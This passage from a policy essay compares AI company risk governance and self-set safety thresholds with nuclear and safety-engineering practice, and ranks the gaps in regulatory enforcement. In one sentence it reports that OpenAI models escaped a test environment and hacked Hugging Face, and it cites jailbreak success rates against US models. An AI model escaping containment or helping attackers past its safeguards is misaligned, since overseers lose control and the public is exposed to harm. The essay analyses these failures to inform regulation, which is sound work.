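|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A committee of the board, or an independent body | Supervise how the company manages the risk |
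| Ownership | Executives in charge of research or products | Assess and reduce the risk from their own models |
| Support and monitoring | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or products | Help the owners and watch how they manage the risk |
| Assurance | Internal auditors, with outside help where appropriate | Tell the board whether the arrangements work |

The European Commission published its October 2026 report on this commitment because companies needed guidance, especially on how to divide responsibilities. The report analyses the legal text, compares it with good practice in other safety-critical industries, and provides a detailed checklist. Companies must also give the people who hold these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a "healthy risk culture".

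Separating these roles should make some failures easier to trace. If a company releases a model with its filter switched off, the AI Office can ask the owner why and the auditors when they last checked. It also discourages a company from letting the executive who wants a release judge its risk alone. But most of these people work for the company and may hold its shares, so the scheme complements an outside regulator and cannot replace one.

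### Do AI thresholds weaken older safety standards?

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute argue that AI companies have adopted the terms of safety engineering without its discipline. The paper is mainly about military uses of AI, but much of its argument applies to company thresholds generally.

Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis, thought that in a democracy, technical experts should measure a risk and society should decide how much of it to tolerate. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies now do both.

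They also object to how companies use safety cases. Traditionally, society first sets a limit, and the safety case then shows that a system meets it. They criticise Google DeepMind for describing a safeguard target that it would set on the basis of a safety case. This reverses the order, because the company would derive the limit from the same safety case that is supposed to show the limit is met.

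Finally, they contrast the vague claims in company frameworks with the "safety integrity levels" that engineers use for protective systems. A system at the lowest level fails between 1% and 10% of the times it is needed, and one at the highest level fails at most once in 10,000. The US models complied with 8% of malicious requests when CAISI tested them with a common jailbreak, which would put them at the lowest level. The comparison is rough, since CAISI deliberately attacked the models, but it shows how far current safeguards are from what engineers expect of critical equipment.

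Defenders of AI thresholds can answer that the older standards rest on failure data that AI does not have. Raman and colleagues warn that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes may give only a very broad range. More testing is not enough, because attackers keep changing their methods. If a filter stops 30,000 automated attacks in a row, its developer can be 95% confident that it fails less than once in 10,000 attacks of that kind, but the result does not show how often it will fail against new kinds of attack.

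This reply justifies doing without precise probabilities for now, but not letting companies set their own limits or release models without anyone's approval. American regulators licensed reactors for about two decades before they had a method for calculating the overall risk, and they made pessimistic assumptions to allow for what they didn't know. The equivalent for AI would be to assume that determined attackers get past the safeguards, as Raman and colleagues propose for some thresholds. That would delay some safe models, which is unavoidable when regulating under this much uncertainty.

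Khlaaf and Myers West are less convincing when they treat dangerous autonomous capabilities as speculative, because OpenAI's models have since escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. They also argue that nobody can assess safety "in general", without a specific use and setting. This makes general-purpose models hard to assess, but a threshold for helping novices make a pathogen specifies a user, a task and a harm.

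### Which gaps matter most

Of the eight conditions, the power to withhold permission and the burden of proof seem the most important, and the lack of failure data matters less than people often assume. This is the order in which the gaps block enforcement, starting with the worst:

1. **Power to withhold permission.** Without it, a regulator usually finds a problem after people have started using the model. If the developer has published the weights, that is too late.
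2. **Burden of proof.** While the regulator has to prove danger, every uncertainty in the tests favours release. Reversing the burden would also give companies a reason to produce better evidence.
3. **Expert staff.** A regulator that must approve each model but can't evaluate it will either accept the company's argument or cause long delays.
4. **A public owner of the limit.** A regulator can enforce a limit that a company wrote, but the company can write a lax one.
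5. **An accepted method.** Companies and regulators will dispute close cases without one, though skilled inspectors can still reject a clearly inadequate argument.
6. **Failure data.** Its absence rules out precise limits on risk. A regulator can still require specific safeguards and check that they work.
7. **Rights to information.** The EU already has strong ones, so the gap is mainly in the United States.
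8. **Protection for people who report breaches.** The existing rules have gaps, but employees in both California and the EU have some protection.

The order of the first and fourth is debatable, because a government that can block models but has published no limit can act arbitrarily, as critics feared in June. A recent change in American nuclear rules suggests that safety limits can be enforced even when operators help choose how safety is measured. K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) explains that under Part 53, a new optional route to a reactor licence, applicants propose their own measures of overall risk and the targets for them. The NRC still sets some limits itself, including a maximum radiation dose of 25 rem over two hours near the plant in certain accidents, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026).

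The Breakthrough Institute's *Part 53* criticizes the rule for not containing a single definition of "safe enough", and predicts that most applicants will fall back on established benchmarks. A company that follows the EU Code is similarly free to choose its own criteria. But a reactor developer can't start operating its reactor until the NRC has accepted its argument, while an AI developer can release a model on the day it sends the AI Office its report.
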